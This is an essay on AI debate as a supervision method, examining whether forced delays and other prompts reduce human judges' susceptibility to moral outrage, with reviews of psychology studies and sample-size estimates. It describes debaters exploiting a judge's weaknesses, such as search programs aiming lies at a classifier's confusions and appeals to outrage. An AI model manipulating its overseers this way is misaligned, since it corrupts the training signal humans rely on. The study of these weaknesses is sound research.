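# Delay, self-distancing, accuracy prompts and cost-benefit questions as checks on moral outrage in judges of AI debate

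## AI debate, its human judges and the pull of moral outrage

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or a language model, and usually knows less about the question than the debaters. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still recognise it.

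A debater can also win by working on the judge's feelings. An obvious one to target is moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived moral violation combined with a wish to condemn or punish. Psychologists have tried several simple ways to reduce the influence of a first reaction on a later judgement, and four of them would fit easily into a judge's instructions or timetable. Almost all the evidence on them comes from experiments that did not involve AI debate.

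### From question to training signal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a zero-sum game. Both debaters receive the same question, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training on the verdict makes the winner's way of arguing a little more likely in future debates and the loser's a little less likely.

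Suppose a hospital must choose between a $1,000,000 liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, and a cheaper infection-control programme that would save more lives. The debater arguing for the programme estimates how many deaths it would prevent. The debater arguing for the transplant replies that letting a child die to balance a budget is monstrous. If the judge gives the transplant debater the win because of the word "monstrous", training makes that debater more likely to use it again, whether or not the transplant was the better choice.

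Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debate follows a single line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to check. The hospital debaters might disagree about how many infections the programme prevents, then about the trial behind that figure, and finally about one number in the trial report, which the judge can look up. In the mathematical analogy, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle only fairly easy problems alone. With two perfect debaters, the same kind of judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a far larger class that includes perfect play in many board games. But the theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, while a real debate has to work with the way human judges react to cases such as a dying child.

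The experiment in the 2018 paper shows on a small scale how debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues hid an image of a handwritten digit from a simple neural network, which acted as the judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with six random pixels. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, because this judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. The debaters were search programs that found these weaknesses using their full access to the judge.

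Systematic error in a judge matters more than random error. Random errors favour no particular style of argument and tend to average out over many debates, but a judge who leans towards whichever side has made the other look wicked consistently rewards that tactic. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for every debate, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates in people's place. Such a model would learn the same bias.

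Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier that makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, perhaps with a threshold between them. They call the threshold an intuition, and nobody has located it. Researchers still worry about the quality of human judgement. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that people judging under time pressure make errors which training then builds into the system.

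Outrage may also interfere with a rule specific to AI debate. To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points go unanswered. They foresaw that a judge might keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown a different point to be misleading. In the hospital debate, the programme debater might prove that the transplant debater had misquoted Johnny's chance of survival. That could decide the debate under the rule, but a judge still angry about the budget remark might not treat it as decisive.

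### What outrage responds to

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, divide moral outrage into harsh judgements of the offender's character, feelings of anger and contempt, and support for punishing or shunning the offender. Punishment is unusually easy in a debate, since the judge can punish a debater by voting for the other one. The judge would cast the same vote if they thought the debater's answer was wrong.

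Johnny comes from one of their experiments, in which 228 people read a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on Johnny's transplant or on equipment and salaries. This is a taboo trade-off, which sets something held sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In the other version, Robert had to choose which of two equally sick boys would get the only liver. On a seven-point scale, outrage at Robert averaged 5.41 when he chose the equipment and salaries and 2.45 when he chose Johnny. In the version with two boys, it stayed near 3.8 whichever boy he saved.

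The debate about the infection-control programme falls between these two stories. It has lives on both sides, as with the two boys, but it also involves money. A debater who wants to anger the judge has reason to describe the choice as a child against a budget, and the word "monstrous" is a quick way to do that. The opponent would do better to describe it as one patient against several. Tetlock and colleagues did not test a mixed case in this experiment, so we can only guess how far either description would move a judge.

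Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, tested whether outrage depends on the harm done or the wrongness of the act. Visitors to a university open day read a newspaper story about an elderly couple who had bought a fund on a bank adviser's recommendation. In some copies, the adviser knew the fund was risky and was earning a premium for selling it; in others, even experts had not known of the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or got it all back. Readers were angrier when the adviser had known (3.24 against 2.39 on a five-point scale). Whether the couple lost money did not significantly affect readers' anger, but it did affect their compassion. Nautilus' *The Case for Being Skeptical of Moral Outrage* reports a similar result from four experiments with 1,065 people, whose outrage depended on whether an act seemed wrong in itself and was mostly independent of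 their empathy for the victims.

The programme debater's best evidence is a count of lives, but if outrage depends more on the accusation than on the harm, a correct count may barely change it.

The separation is less clean than the bank story suggests. When Landmann and Hess switched to a story about researchers who had reported a useless drug as effective, readers were angrier if the drug was for high blood pressure than if it was for wrinkles. Most of that difference seemed to come from feeling closer to the patients with high blood pressure. A named five-year-old would presumably have the same effect, but more strongly. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2022) goes further and ties outrage specifically to the combination of a guilty intention and severe harm. In both accounts, somebody must appear to have done wrong on purpose. *Retributive Philanthropy*,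 a study of angry donors to an online fundraising campaign, defines the trigger for outrage the same way.

Outrage also depends on things irrelevant to the case. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, 1,168 people rated their outrage at the conduct of the film producer Harvey Weinstein and of the comedian Louis CK, the less severe case. Outrage at Louis CK averaged 6.53 among those who considered him second and 5.94 among those who considered him first. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* links stronger punitive feeling to the belief that other people also condemn the act. A debater could exploit either effect, by opening with an atrocity or by saying that any decent person would be appalled.

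The participants in these studies read an account and filled in rating scales. They were not judging a debate, and no opponent answered the accusation on the offender's behalf. A good rebuttal might reduce judges' outrage before they reach a verdict, but these studies cannot show whether it does.

### Fast feeling, slower reasoning

All four checks draw on the dual-process idea, which roughly divides thinking into Type 1, which is fast and intuitive, and Type 2, which is slow and deliberate. Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to reflect mostly Type 1 thinking, and would like AI training to draw on both types. Applied to outrage, the hypothesis is that anger arises faster than reasoning about the evidence, so a judge who is given time or direction to deliberate will reach a verdict that depends less on anger.

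A forced delay makes the judge wait a minimum time before giving a verdict. In self-distancing, the judge considers their own reaction as an outside observer would. An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that draws attention to whether a claim is true. A cost-benefit prompt is an instruction to list and weigh the consequences of each option before deciding.

The hypothesis could easily be wrong. A judge who waits ten minutes before deciding about Johnny might use the time to check the infection figures, or to find better reasons for a verdict already reached in anger. Irving and Askell reviewed early evidence on a related problem, belief bias, which is the habit of rating an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The results were mixed. Two studies found that time pressure affected belief bias and a third did not. Another found, against most people's expectations,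 that strong negative emotion reduced it. Irving and Askell therefore left open whether people judge calm debates better than emotional ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists as a question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts when people rate AI outputs, given that slower raters produce less training data.

Taboo trade-offs pose a separate problem. In the Johnny experiment, people were more outraged at Robert when he had agonised over the million dollars than when he had decided quickly (4.48 against 3.23). When the choice was between two boys who needed the same liver, the pattern reversed, and people thought better of him for deliberating longer. Participants were rating someone else's deliberation, so the results do not show how deliberating affects a judge. But Tetlock and colleagues theorise that people also feel tainted by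 considering such a trade themselves. A judge told to weigh Johnny's life against a sum of money may find the instruction itself offensive.

### How to read the results

Research on the four checks reports results in a few standard forms, including the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 60 of 100 judges side with the transplant debater when they vote immediately, and 50 of 100 do so after a delay, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, without the delay and 50 to 50, or 1, with it. The odds ratio for the delay is then 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio makes the change look bigger than the percentages do, and readers can easily misread 0.67 as "a third fewer judges" when the number drops from 60 to 50.

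Hedges' g suits outcomes measured on a scale, such as ratings of anger. It is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations (roughly how far individual scores typically lie from their average), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of about 0.2 is small. Based on the published averages, the bank adviser's dishonesty raised readers' anger by a g of about 0.76, and considering Louis CK second raised outrage at him by about 0.25.

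Either kind of estimate should come with a confidence interval. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices, none of them aimed at anger, moved human debate judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If researchers repeated such a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. This one excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. For one device, extra length, the estimate was larger at 11.1 points, but far fewer judges had seen it and the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. That is no proof that length is harmless, since the data fit a large effect about as well as a negligible one. (For an odds ratio, the value to look for inside the interval is 1 instead of zero.)

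A single study can still mislead, particularly if the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the data. A preregistered replication guards against this by repeating an earlier study with a method and analysis that the researchers publicly committed to before collecting the data. A repeat without preregistration can also be informative. Landmann and Hess ran the bank story a second time, with psychology students, and the adviser's dishonesty again made readers angrier. In the first study, it had also made readers more willing to give up money in a hypothetical choice to punish him, but that effect was not significant in the second.

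## How to tell a better verdict from a calmer one

Suppose the hospital judge waits ten minutes before voting, feels less angry by the end, and picks the infection-control programme over Johnny's transplant. The calmer verdict is better only if the programme was the better choice, and the judge's mood doesn't show whether it was.

A check can lower the judge's anger, which a rating scale can measure. It can also move verdicts away from the side whose debater appeals to the judge's outrage, or make verdicts more accurate, which a tester can measure only by knowing the right answer. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a judge may calm down and vote the same way, or stay furious and still notice that the infection figures are sound. Since training uses only the verdict, anger ratings are useful mainly for explaining why verdicts did or didn't change.

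### Twenty changed verdicts and no gain in accuracy

In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, the outraged side is right in exactly 50. One group of judges decides them unaided, and a similar group decides them with a check.

| | Chose the outraged side when it was right (of 50) | Chose the outraged side when it was wrong (of 50) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40 | 25 | 65 |
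| With the check | 30 | 15 | 65 |

The unaided judges give 40 correct verdicts when the outraged side is right and 25 when it is wrong, for a total of 65. With the check, they give 30 and 35, which is also 65. The check moves 20 verdicts away from the outraged side, correcting ten and making ten others wrong. A tester who looked only at the debates where the outraged side was wrong would see errors fall from 25 to 15 and recommend the check.

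Psychologists would say that the check changed response bias but not discernment. Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true claims than false ones or, in this case, how much more often judges choose the outraged side when it is right than when it is wrong. Without the check, judges choose that side 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, a gap of 30 points. With the check, the figures are 60% and 30%, so the gap is the same. Response bias is the general readiness to choose that side, whether it is right or wrong. The check reduces that side's share of all verdicts from 65% to 45%.

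With a different mix of debates, the same check could look much better or much worse. If the outraged side were right in only 20 of the 100, judges with these habits would get 56 verdicts right unaided and 68 with the check. If it were right in 80, they would get 74 right unaided and 62 with the check. Nobody knows how often the outraged side will be right in real debates, and the proportion may change as debaters learn which appeals win. The safest test is to have the outraged side be right in half the debates and wrong in the other half, and to report accuracy separately for each half.

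Even the 30-point gap is an imperfect measure of discernment. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, warn that such differences mix discernment with response bias. A judge who hardly ever chooses the outraged side has little room to show a gap. Our unaided judges might become warier of the outraged side while staying just as good at telling when it is right. If they then chose it only 20% of the time when it was right, the standard statistical model of these judgements implies that they would choose it about 5% of the time when it was wrong. The gap would halve to 15 points with no loss of discernment.

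Seabrooke and colleagues avoid this problem by using ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. A debate tester could likewise ask judges how confident they are, then plot how often they accept the outraged side when it is right against how often they accept it when it is wrong, at each level of confidence. The area under the curve measures discernment, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

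Seabrooke and colleagues studied an online game that teaches players to spot misinformation. Earlier data, analysed this way, had mostly shown that players became more suspicious of all headlines but no better at telling true from false. A large Indian study was an exception, but it had given everyone one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of their 150 players and found no improvement, so the second set in the Indian study may simply have been easier. A debate study could make the same mistake if judges used the check on one batch of debates and gave unaided verdicts on another.

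### What happened when courts warned jurors

Courts have tried to make jurors more careful with eyewitness testimony, and the results closely resemble those in the table. In 2012, New Jersey introduced a long jury instruction explaining how memory fails and how a police lineup can mislead a witness. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction on 335 mock jurors, who watched a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions, the police had run the lineup properly. In others, they had used too few photographs, asked leading questions and let an officer who knew the suspect run it.

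Jurors who heard a basic instruction convicted 26% of the time after the good lineup and 23% after the bad one. With the New Jersey instruction, those figures were 12% and 9%. Convictions fell by 14 points in both cases, even though the New Jersey instruction included the standard that a lineup should have at least six photographs, and the bad lineup had five while the good one had eight. The instruction therefore made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling the good lineup from the bad one. *Henderson Instructions*, a separate test of the New Jersey wording with 468 adults, also found general scepticism.

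An instruction can also make discernment worse. Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a warning used by American courts since the 1970s cut convictions from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. When the identification was weak, only about 3% of jurors convicted with or without the warning. The warning almost stopped jurors from distinguishing strong evidence from weak, which they had been doing quite well.

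Still, some instructions work. Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, gave mock jurors short reasons to ignore how confident a witness seemed in court and consider how confident the witness had been at the lineup. In a study of 2,911 people, this helped jurors distinguish more reliable witnesses from less reliable ones. Perhaps the instruction worked because it gave jurors one comparison to make instead of a long list like the New Jersey instruction's.

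Such safeguards seem to succeed less often than they fail. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports on a related one, expert testimony about eyewitness memory. The testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but more sensitive to the quality of the evidence in only 2 of the 8 that measured this. Warnings can also have no effect, as in *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025).

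None of these warnings concerned anger, and criminal trials also differ from debates. A doubtful juror can acquit without believing the defence, but a debate judge who becomes suspicious of one side has to vote for the other. General suspicion of emotional debaters would therefore help their opponents win, even when those opponents are wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

Accuracy is easy to measure when someone knows the answer. But as Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, since developers could train directly on the truth if they had it. They suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. That would work for how many infections the hospital programme prevents, but not for whether the hospital should spend the money on Johnny.

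For questions like that, a tester can still look for signs of bad judging, such as inconsistency across framings. The tester could show the same judge the hospital debate twice with identical facts, described once as a child against a budget and once as one patient against several. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Moral judgements do seem vulnerable to such changes. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and found that the ranking of two actions could reverse when the format of the question changed.

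Most research on framing shows each version of a case to a different group. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this method cannot accurately estimate the size of the effects. If a change in framing moves 20 judges towards the transplant and 20 away from it, the group totals stay the same and the framing appears to have no effect. Showing both versions to each judge reveals all 40 switches. But judges may remember their first verdict and repeat it to seem consistent, so the two versions should be separated by time and other debates.

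A judge can also be consistently wrong. Someone who always votes for the cheaper option would pass every framing test. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave two language models several versions of each question in a finance set. The models were wrong on about 6% of the questions they answered consistently and 34% of the rest, so consistency was some evidence of accuracy. But they answered consistently so often that 60% of their errors were on those questions. The proportions may be quite different for people judging moral questions. Consistency tests on people are also expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its 19,500 comparisons with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days.

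Another sign of bad judging is that emotive wording changes the verdict without adding information. Irving and Askell cite a hiring study in which researchers sent out about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The researchers didn't need to know which applicants deserved a call to see that the names affected who got one, when they should have made no difference. A debate tester could similarly delete only the word "monstrous" from the transplant debater's speech and see whether the verdicts change.

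A judge who ignored the debate would do very well on this measure. The tester therefore also needs versions in which something relevant changes, such as the number of deaths the programme would prevent. A good judge should respond to that number and not to the word "monstrous". The mock trials worked on the same principle. The defendant was fictional, so there was no true guilt to discover, but a badly run lineup should still have counted for less than a well-run one.

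The last measure is whether judges agree with their own verdicts later. Irving and Askell describe an ideal answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Asking the judge again a week later is a crude approximation of this. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same moral dilemmas on two occasions, and some contradicted themselves. Their summary, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), adds that judgments about sacrificing one person for others were not unusually unstable compared with judgments about other moral questions.

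Judges will therefore change some verdicts whatever the tester does, and a study needs an unaided group to show how many. The second verdict is also not necessarily wiser. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that changes in moral judgement were hard to explain by people changing their minds in light of reasons. Measuring agreement with a follow-up verdict also favours a forced delay. A judge who votes a day after reading the debate is a day closer to the follow-up, and might agree with it more often even if the wait didn't improve their reasoning.

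All of these measures can catch a bad judge, but a bad judge can also pass them. Irving and Askell similarly argue that researchers need known answers at first to find out whether a method of selecting good judges works. Before relying on consistency or later agreement for the hospital question, a tester should find out whether judges who do well on those measures are also right more often in debates with known answers.

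### When anger fits the case

Deleting "monstrous" is a fair test because the word adds no facts. But a debater can also anger a judge by revealing a real wrong. The transplant debater might show that the hospital manager took a bribe from the company selling the infection-control equipment. The judge would then be angry about something they ought to take seriously.

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about the emotions of real judges. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested whether judges follow the law or their feelings about the people in a case. Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, accepts their evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway rulings that should depend only on the law. But Maroney calls the choice between emotion and reason false, because the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of judicial emotion.

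Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that anger can be the right response to a wrong, even when it makes matters worse. Anger is apt only if there is a genuine moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying your cooking would be disproportionate. Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who recognised every injustice and felt nothing might behave perfectly well, but would still be missing something valuable.

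Srinivasan begins with a debate at the Cambridge Union in 1965. James Baldwin argued that the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans, and described forced labour, rape and murder as matters of historical record. His opponent, William F. Buckley Jr., agreed that the situation was terrible, but asked what anyone could do about it now and warned that continued anger would meet with violence. A judge told to distrust whichever speaker made them angrier would have marked Baldwin down for his accurate account of these wrongs.

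Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, replies that people can recognise a wrong and object to it without getting angry. We can tell a friend that they behaved badly and that we are disappointed, without wishing them harm. Paytas distinguishes anger by its hostility and desire to retaliate. Anger also distorts judgement, making people decide hastily and see malice in ambiguous behaviour. On this view, a calm judge could give the bribe its full weight and be less likely to misread the rest of the debate.

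Using anger as evidence is also a problem. In *Haters gonna hate*, Bertram (2019) finds Srinivasan persuasive but observes that we need an independent account of morality to say when anger is apt. A debate judge also needs independent facts, because the judge's anger cannot settle whether the manager took a bribe if the debaters disagree about it. Srinivasan would call anger based on a justified but mistaken belief excusable but not apt, and a debater who lied convincingly about the bribe could produce that kind of anger.

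I think Paytas's argument is stronger for debate judges. Srinivasan mainly defends the anger of people who have suffered injustice and largely sets aside uninvolved third parties, which judges usually are. Srinivasan also values anger as a way of appreciating a wrong, which is different from reaching an accurate verdict. Still, Srinivasan's argument is a good reason not to count a drop in anger as a success in itself, and Paytas's reply works only if calm judges give wrongdoing its full weight.

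A tester could find out whether calmer judges also give better verdicts by including some debates where real wrongdoing bears on the answer, and checking whether calmer judges overlook it. In other debates, the side guilty of real wrongdoing should be right about the question. For instance, a programme's manager might have taken a bribe, but the programme might still save more lives than the alternative.

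### How many judges a test would need

Liu and colleagues measured an 8.6-point shift towards manipulative debaters among 369 judges, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Those figures are enough to estimate how many judges a study would need to test whether a check reduces the shift. The researcher would randomly assign judges to two groups, one with the check and one without, and compare the shift in each. If the check halved the shift, the difference between the groups would be 4.3 points.

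1. The interval is 14.2 − 2.9 = 11.3 points wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors (1.96 on each side of the estimate), so the standard error is 11.3 ÷ 3.92, or about 2.88 points.
2. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. Multiplying 2.88 by √369 gives about 55.4 points of variation per judge.
3. With *n* judges in each arm, the difference between the two shifts has a standard error of 55.4 × √(2/*n*).
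4. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) at the 5% significance level. For that, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 + 0.84.
5. Solving for *n* gives 2 × (2.8 × 55.4 ÷ 4.3)², or roughly 2,600 judges per arm.

A check that removed the whole shift would produce a difference of 8.6 points. Doubling the difference cuts the number of judges needed to a quarter, or about 650 per arm. A study the size of Liu and colleagues', split into two arms, would have fewer than 200 judges in each and could easily miss even an effect this large.

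These figures are rough. If the true shift were 14.2 points, about 950 judges per arm would be enough to detect a check that halved it, but if it were 2.9 points, each arm would need about 23,000. Liu and colleagues planned for a fifth of their judges to see a debate with no manipulation. Those judges contribute little to the estimate of the shift, so leaving them out would reduce the numbers somewhat. The bigger uncertainty is that none of the styles was an appeal to outrage, so a small pilot should measure the shift such an appeal produces before anyone pays for 5,200 judges.

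Each side should also speak first equally often in both arms, because speaking order can affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That 22-point gap is far larger than the effect the study is meant to detect.

Halving the shift would be useful even if accuracy did not improve, because debaters in training would gain less from manipulation. But if each style appears equally often on the right and wrong sides, the shift can disappear while the number of correct verdicts stays the same, much as in the 100 debates. A researcher who wants to claim better verdicts has to calculate the sample size for accuracy separately. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% correct, with one debate per judge, takes (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30), or about 1,400 judges per arm.

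## How long to make a judge wait

A forced delay is the easiest of the four checks to build, because the debate software only has to hide the voting buttons until a set time has passed, and the judge has no instructions to misread or ignore. Choosing the length is harder, because longer waits have not reliably had bigger effects. Researchers have made people wait for anything from one second to a full day, usually before they judged a moral dilemma or responded to an unfair offer of money.

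### Three minutes to think about a lifeboat

In the best-known moral dilemmas, someone can save several people by harming one. For example, a crew member on an overcrowded lifeboat can throw a passenger overboard to keep the boat afloat. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that the idea of manhandling an innocent person provokes a fast, emotional "no", and that people who say "yes" have usually overridden that reaction by counting the lives at stake. Overriding it takes time, so people who have to wait before answering should say "no" less often.

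Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested whether time to answer changes moral judgments in 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read each dilemma for up to 35 seconds and then saw a question asking whether the action was right. One group had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas where harming someone was the means of saving the others, the hurried students said "no" 52% of the time, compared with 31% of the time for those who waited.

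Waiting made no clear difference in the other dilemmas. When the harm was a side effect of the rescue, 21% of hurried answers and 26% of delayed ones were "no". In dilemmas that involved no rough handling, the figures were 42% and 35%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The hospital debate looks more like these cases than like the lifeboat case. Nobody has to touch Johnny to fund the infection-control programme, and his death would be a side effect of spending the money elsewhere.

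A second experiment, with 80 students, used instructions instead of set times. Students told to answer quickly and intuitively said "no" to the same three dilemmas 50% of the time, against 32% for students told to deliberate for as long as they liked. Those who deliberated took only about 12 seconds on average, yet their answers were almost identical to those of the students who had waited three minutes. Suter and Hertwig also distracted 34 people for three minutes before asking for intuitive answers, and 31% of those answers were "no". The groups were small, but the similar results suggest that most of the three-minute wait was unnecessary and that it hardly mattered what people did during it.

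Neither experiment had a group that answered at its own pace. The deadline, rather than the wait, could have caused the 21-point gap if people with eight seconds to approve a killing say "no" to be safe. Suter and Hertwig also didn't measure emotion, so their results can't show that a feeling faded, and the lifeboat dilemma has no agreed right answer.

### Two meta-analyses and a small effect

Larger studies have mostly found less of an effect. Researchers later gave similar dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some answered under time pressure or after a delay, and others answered with or without a distracting task. Neither time nor distraction changed their moral judgements.

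Two recent meta-analyses cover this research. The smaller one combines 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Its pooled effect is in the direction Greene predicts (Hedges' g = 0.06, 95% interval 0.00 to 0.12) but is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The larger one, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), pools 731 results from 139 studies. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, even when they would do more good than harm. People thinking intuitively gave the rule-following answer slightly more often than people who deliberated (pooled odds ratio 1.18, interval 1.10 to 1.26).

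To see how small that is, suppose exactly half of the people who deliberate give the rule-following answer.

1. Their odds of giving it are 50 to 50, or 1.
2. The odds for people thinking intuitively are 1 × 1.18, or 1.18.
3. Odds of 1.18 correspond to a share of 1.18 ÷ (1 + 1.18), or about 54%.

Deliberation would then change about four answers in every hundred. The ends of the interval give 52% and 56%. By comparison, the gap in the Basel lifeboat-type dilemmas corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 54% to 50%, a tester would need about 2,400 judges per arm, calculated as (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.50 × 0.50).

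One analysis reports a significant effect and the other doesn't, but their estimates are close. Multiplying a Hedges' g by about 1.81 gives the approximate logarithm of an odds ratio. The smaller analysis's g of 0.06 therefore converts to an odds ratio of about 1.11, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.24, which overlaps most of the larger analysis's range. Only the larger analysis, with about twice as many studies, has enough data to distinguish a slight effect from zero.

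The two analyses also differ in scope. The smaller one covers only English-language studies that asked adults what someone should do, and excludes those that asked what participants themselves would do or which outcome they would prefer. It includes four ways of changing how people think: altering the time they have, occupying their memory, tiring or stressing them, and instructing or nudging them to reflect. *Intuitive deontology?* searched published and unpublished work for experiments on intuitive and deliberate judgement.

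Publication bias could account for much of an effect this small. The smaller analysis included suspiciously few small studies that contradicted Greene. One standard correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, lowers the estimate to −0.02. Another lowers it to −0.11 but tends to overcorrect. The positive results also came mainly from students and from Europeans (g = 0.15 in each group), and the Basel participants were students at a European university.

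The bigger problem for someone designing a debate is that neither pooled figure measures the effect of a forced delay. By the smaller analysis's own list, only 11 of its 68 studies made anyone wait. Seven of those also told people to deliberate or think carefully, so their results cannot separate the effect of the wait from that of the instruction. The other four, including the first Basel experiment, compared people who had to wait with people who had to hurry. None of the 68 compared a plain delay with letting people answer in their own time, which is the choice the designer faces.

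The studies that combined several methods, usually instructions plus a delay or a deadline, are no more promising. Their pooled effect was −0.09, meaning that people encouraged to deliberate gave slightly *more* rule-following answers, though the result was barely significant.

Capraro (2019) describes further problems with experiments that control response time in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*. A researcher can force everyone to wait by hiding a button, but cannot force anyone to answer quickly. Excluding people who miss the deadline leaves only naturally fast responders, while including them leaves people in the "hurried" group who did not hurry. People can also start deliberating while they read the instructions, before any clock starts. A debate judge has much longer to deliberate, and may have settled on a verdict several speeches before the delay begins.

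### Ten minutes after an insulting offer

The dilemma studies show whether time changes the moral rule people apply. The ultimatum game gives better evidence about anger. In this game, two players divide a sum such as €10. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of €2 costs the responder €2 and the proposer €8, so it punishes the proposer. Responders almost always accept fair offers but often reject offers below 40% of the total, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger*.

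*Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010) reports the most striking effect of a delay. In Maastricht, 168 undergraduates played the ultimatum game once, with €10 to split. Some responders answered the offer immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. Others saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and then answered, about ten minutes later. Nobody accepted €1 immediately, but 66% of €1 offers were accepted after the delay. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%.

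Those percentages come from very few people, since each version had only 42 responders and the most relevant are the minority who received €1 or €2. Grimm and Mengel also did not tell responders to reflect during the delay. They used three questionnaires, one with neutral questions such as the person's favourite colour, one resembling an intelligence test and one about social justice. They found no difference between the three, but with so few low offers they could have detected only a very large one. Responders may have become less angry simply because they had something else to do.

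A full day had a much weaker effect in a larger experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, recruited 1,250 people online. Proposers could offer to split ten units evenly or to keep eight and give the responder two. Some pairs played for cash, at €1 a unit. Others played for lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average, with a small chance of winning €500. Responders answered immediately and then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later.

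| | Unfair offers | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours | Changed to accepting | Changed to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 31 (28%) | 23 (21%) | 11 | 3 |
| Cash | 94 | 40 (43%) | 37 (39%) | 9 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. The drop in rejections was statistically significant among the lottery players (p = 0.029) but not among the cash players. However, the lottery result used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test gives about 0.057. The two groups also did not clearly differ from each other. Of the people who changed their minds, 11 of 14 in the lottery group and 9 of 15 in the cash group switched to accepting, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both groups, rejections fell from 71 to 60 out of 206, or by about five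 percentage points.

Even that small drop may not be entirely due to the wait, because no participants were asked to answer again without one. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, point out that asking people to reconsider makes them more likely to change their answers. Wanting to seem consistent makes them less likely to, and both effects would apply to a debate judge who votes, waits and votes again.

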